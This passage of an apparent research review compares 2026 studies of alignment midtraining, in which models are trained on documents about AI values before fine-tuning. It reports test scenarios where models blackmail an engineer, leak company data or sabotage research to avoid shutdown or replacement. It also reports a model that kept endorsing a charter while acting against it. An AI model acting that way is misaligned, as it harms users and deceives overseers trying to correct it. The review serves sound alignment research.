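Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to separate two effects. Pro-American documents might make a model more pro-American whatever happens next, or they might change what it learns from the cheese. Let $T(m, f)$ be the strength of the value, with $m = 1$ if the model had the documents and $f = 1$ if it had the cheese conversations. The documents change what the model learns from the cheese only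 if

$$T(1,1) - T(0,1) - T(1,0) + T(0,0) > 0$$

Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six showed a clear positive effect, one showed a marginal effect and five showed no reliable effect. For three of the six models, the version trained on pro-American documents was *less* pro-American with the cheese conversations than without them. So the documents often changed the models' values by themselves, but they didn't reliably guide how the models interpreted later examples. Each result comes from a single training run, compared with four in the original, and some of the original data were unavailable.

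Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In the agentic misalignment test, a model runs a company's email, discovers that it may soon be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They then trained two Qwen models, first on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec and then on ordinary conversations in which an assistant follows it.

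Training on documents and then on conversations reduced misaligned conduct from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning about the spec left rates of 48 and 14 per cent. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone did as well as the combination. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and largely confirmed this, though for Qwen3 they measured 11 per cent with documents and 14 without, a much smaller advantage.

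Both Qwen models had already been through post-training, so they had values before this training began. The content of the spec may have been new to them, but the training had to overcome their existing tendency to protect themselves.

Qwen2.5 needed only about one-fortieth as many example conversations to reach a given level of good conduct if it was trained on the documents first. This advantage shrank as the number of conversations increased. With up to 80,000 conversations, Qwen3 trained on reasoning alone did about as well as the version also trained on the documents, and both showed almost no misaligned conduct. A harder test might still show a difference between them.

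The content of the spec also mattered. Li and colleagues compared three versions: five bare rules, the same rules with explanations, and the same rules split into many subrules. Both longer versions improved conduct, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety policy to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

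### Anthropic's work on Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on documents about their "constitution", the company's statement of how Claude should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers dealt with a failure of the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first generated tens of thousands of situations much like the test, in which doing wrong would help the model achieve its goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average rate of misconduct on three such tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction that led the model to discuss its values, and removed the instruction before training. The model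 behaved well in both sets, but training on the responses that gave ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

In a very different dataset, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. Training on three million tokens of this data matched the best result from 85 million tokens of the temptation data, which was around 1 per cent, and the model also did better on a broader test of its conduct.

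The experiments show that the text around a correct choice matters a great deal, but they don't show which part of it matters, so the reasons may not have made the difference alone. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. Rewriting can improve the reasons in an answer, but also its tone, its caution and the advice itself.

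Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, then on a small set of general conversations. Its blackmail rate was 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained only on the conversations. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Turning documents into questions and answers made them less effective at teaching the constitution, perhaps because a model learns most of its knowledge from documents.

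### Falling back on the pretraining prior

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail to the model reverting to its pretraining prior. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so little of it applied when the model was given a company's emails and threatened with shutdown. The model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

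A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows what this would imply. Let $c$ be how well safety training covers a situation, from 0 to 1. Then

$$p_{\text{bad}} = c\,p_{\text{trained}} + (1 - c)\,p_{\text{prior}}$$

Suppose the model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time in situations its training fully covers and 60 per cent of the time where it has only its prior. With coverage of $c = 0.7$, it misbehaves about 19 per cent of the time. The developer can cut this to about 7 per cent either by extending coverage to 0.9 or by using documents to lower the misbehaviour rate under the prior to 20 per cent. The formula also fits the shrinking advantage in the Qwen experiments, since the prior has less influence as coverage approaches 1.

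The researchers' most direct evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the prompt had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had apparently attached good conduct to the Claude character, and under another name the model drew more on its expectations about AIs in general. This is consistent with selection, with the name helping to pick the character. But the rate of misconduct was still high under the name Claude, so the name can't explain most of it. A new name also makes the prompt less like the training data, which would by itself weaken ordinary generalisation.

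They also argue that reinforcement learning didn't cause the blackmail, since misconduct fell during it. This argument is weaker because their experiment included only tasks aimed at harmlessness, the ones most likely to reduce misconduct. If training on coding or other tasks had encouraged ruthless conduct in the original models, this experiment wouldn't have shown it.

The same experiment is better evidence that the benefits of documents last. Four versions of a small Claude model, one without constitutional documents and three with them, went through this reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead, and the researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other. This is evidence that the benefits persist when later training encourages the same behaviour.

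After the training, the model answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", which fits less well with the idea that it had adopted the constitution as its own. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, using its own constitution and training tasks. Much of the evaluation was also its own, and Claude helped write the training data. Outsiders can't repeat the work without the weights and the training tasks. Some of the researchers who ran the Qwen experiments also work at Anthropic, but they released their trained models, which let Baines and colleagues check the results.

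### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a less encouraging result two months earlier, in March 2026. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and trained it on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, about 340 million tokens. One version was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

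On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences than in the original study. The differences mostly disappeared in conversation. The models trained on documents about good and bad AIs scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's model spec and of deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic. The model trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a sixth, which measures concern for human well-being in hard trade-offs. Documents about good AIs helped on the seventh, a blackmail scenario.

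The models trained on either set of documents scored at or above the third model on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that reading about misconduct of any kind may make the issue more prominent for the model, whether or not the AI in the document chooses to misbehave. That would also fit the odd result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where documents about bad AIs helped.

On tests where the three models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. The model trained on documents about good AIs was the best at not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but the worst on a task that involved checking long documents. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the training documents on both the chat and the agent tests.

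This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the reversion hypothesis. Without any safety training, $c$ is close to zero, so the prior should have determined the models' behaviour and the documents should have had their largest effect. Either the documents failed to change the prior for situations unlike those they covered, or the reasoning training taught the models habits that displaced it. OpenAI's researchers describe the findings as preliminary. They tried only one kind of document, used no ordinary text alongside it, and don't rule out that 340 million tokens were too few. Like Anthropic, they tested a private model, partly with private tests.

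### When later training disagrees or has nothing to say

In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues varied the later training. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. The dispatcher can follow a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-weight model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount of text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Then they fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice.

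When the two motives later favoured different choices, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. This repeats the cheese result much more clearly. But replacing just 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced charter-following in the first model from 90 to 13 per cent and profit-seeking in the second from 92 to 46 per cent.

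All the evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive is right came from 164 examples, two per cent of the total, because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. Those 164 all favoured the same motive, so on the Bayesian account they should outweigh the documents. But the result does rule out relying on documents to protect a value against a small amount of bad data, which developers can easily include by mistake. The charter motive may have weakened more than the profit motive because the model was already somewhat inclined to save money.

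The model that now chose profit endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so a developer who asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

Reading the documents first helped the Qwen models resist contrary examples, but their misaligned conduct still increased as those examples became more common. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the conversations that followed the spec with ones that violated it. With 2 per cent replaced, misaligned conduct in Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 per cent if the model had read the documents, compared with 65 per cent if it hadn't. With 20 per cent replaced, the model that had read the documents showed as much misaligned conduct as it had before any of this training.

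The documents also had only a weak effect on rules that the examples never demonstrated. In one version, the fine-tuning examples followed five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed an AI applying those two clauses with general descriptions of the clauses. When they used reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples, without letting the model reason first, the charter documents increased charter-following by 8 points rather than 34.

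Even unrelated training can remove the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that link being a good AI assistant with concern for animals. This model scored 77 per cent on 26 questions about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on a similar number of questions and answers. They then trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the document-trained model scored 48 per cent and the other scored 42 per cent. After 5,000, both scored 52 per cent.

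The documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so the first gap may reflect the amount of text more than its form. The score may also favour the documents, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote them and graded the answers. Documents that two other models wrote to the same template led to lower scores. But neither problem would explain why the advantage then disappeared.

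Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they began with a model already trained as an assistant. The order of training may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary SFT also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which began with a base model. Reinforcement learning did not have the same effect in that experiment. A follow-up paper, *Helpfulness Hurts* (Brazilek and Seawell, 2026), finds that the damage from post-training depends on the domain.

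Midtraining can also leave an unwanted disposition in place and change only when it appears. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a method meant to make a model associate risky advice with an invented token, so that it won't give such advice when the token is absent. When the researchers put the token into the prompt, misconduct rose sharply in every treated model, to about the level of untreated models.

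### Facts about the world and facts about the assistant

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, seems at first to contradict this approach, because stated preferences carried over to models' actions more readily than implanted facts did. Researchers trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect weakened on questions further from the training topics, but it changed the models' behaviour on a separate task that measures gender bias. They also trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. These documents changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not their behaviour on later tasks.

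The example of the shopper and her fluoride toothpaste suggests why. A new belief changes what she buys only because she already wants healthy teeth. Similarly, a model can learn a lot about factory farms without becoming more inclined to act on it. The documents in the Claude and Qwen experiments are different because they describe what the assistant itself values, and a model that plays the assistant can apply that directly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found some evidence for this when documents that described compassion for animals as typical of AI assistants raised compassion more than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI.

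A model that can state the assistant's values may still not act on them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's good traits and then on conversations that display them. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

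| Study | Subject of the documents | Later training | Where documents helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | AIs in the test's own dilemmas | General SFT and DPO, with safety data on misuse | Multiple-choice dilemmas |
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons for it | Conversations that follow the spec | Agent facing replacement |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, admirable AIs | General SFT, then harmlessness training | Blackmail and similar temptations |
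| OpenAI | Same as *Alignment Pretraining* | Mathematics, code and reasoning | Multiple-choice dilemmas, blackmail |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's traits | Conversations that show the traits | Most of four safety tests |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | AI assistants' concern for animals | Unrelated instructions | Animal welfare, until 5,000 later examples |

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they didn't all run the same tests. On Tice and colleagues' questions, OpenAI found an effect in the same direction as they had, and its good documents also helped on the blackmail test, Anthropic's main example. If OpenAI had published only those two tests, its study would look like a modest success. Anthropic's documents might have looked less impressive on OpenAI's other tests, although they did improve results on a broader assessment of conduct.

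The difference between the documents is another likely cause. OpenAI used accounts of unnamed or fictional AIs making particular choices, while Anthropic's documents explain principles and attach them to Claude, the character the model is later trained to play. A model can learn from a news story that some AI reported a security flaw without learning anything about itself.

Later training probably matters most. In the Qwen experiments, misconduct was lowest when the documents were followed by conversations that put the same spec into practice. In Anthropic's, reinforcement learning rewarded conduct that the documents had already described. OpenAI's models were never trained on conversations that showed the good conduct. Their training on mathematics and code didn't contradict the documents, but the animal-welfare study suggests that even irrelevant training can remove the documents' effect.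 Anthropic's blackmail result fits this explanation less well, because it required only general conversations after the documents, though far fewer than in a full course of post-training.

Google DeepMind's study comes closest to an independent test, because it used another company's model and followed the Qwen recipe. The conversations improved conduct on all four safety tests, which were designed to differ from the training data. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the conversations. But the researchers spent many weeks without a positive result, and early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Results improved when they started from a pretrained model, rewrote the documents heavily, and used a fuller description of the traits that explained how to weigh them against one another. A weak result with a first set of documents, like OpenAI's, is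 therefore roughly what one would expect even if the method can work.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on a large model. The most useful experiment would keep OpenAI's model and tests and change only the documents, from fictional scenarios to a spec for the assistant with explanations. It would then repeat both versions with a few thousand added conversations that follow the spec. If the explained spec helped only when the conversations were added, the missing demonstrations would account for most of the disagreement. If it helped neither with nor without them, the more likely cause would be the heavy reasoning training, which Li and colleagues' experiments did not include.
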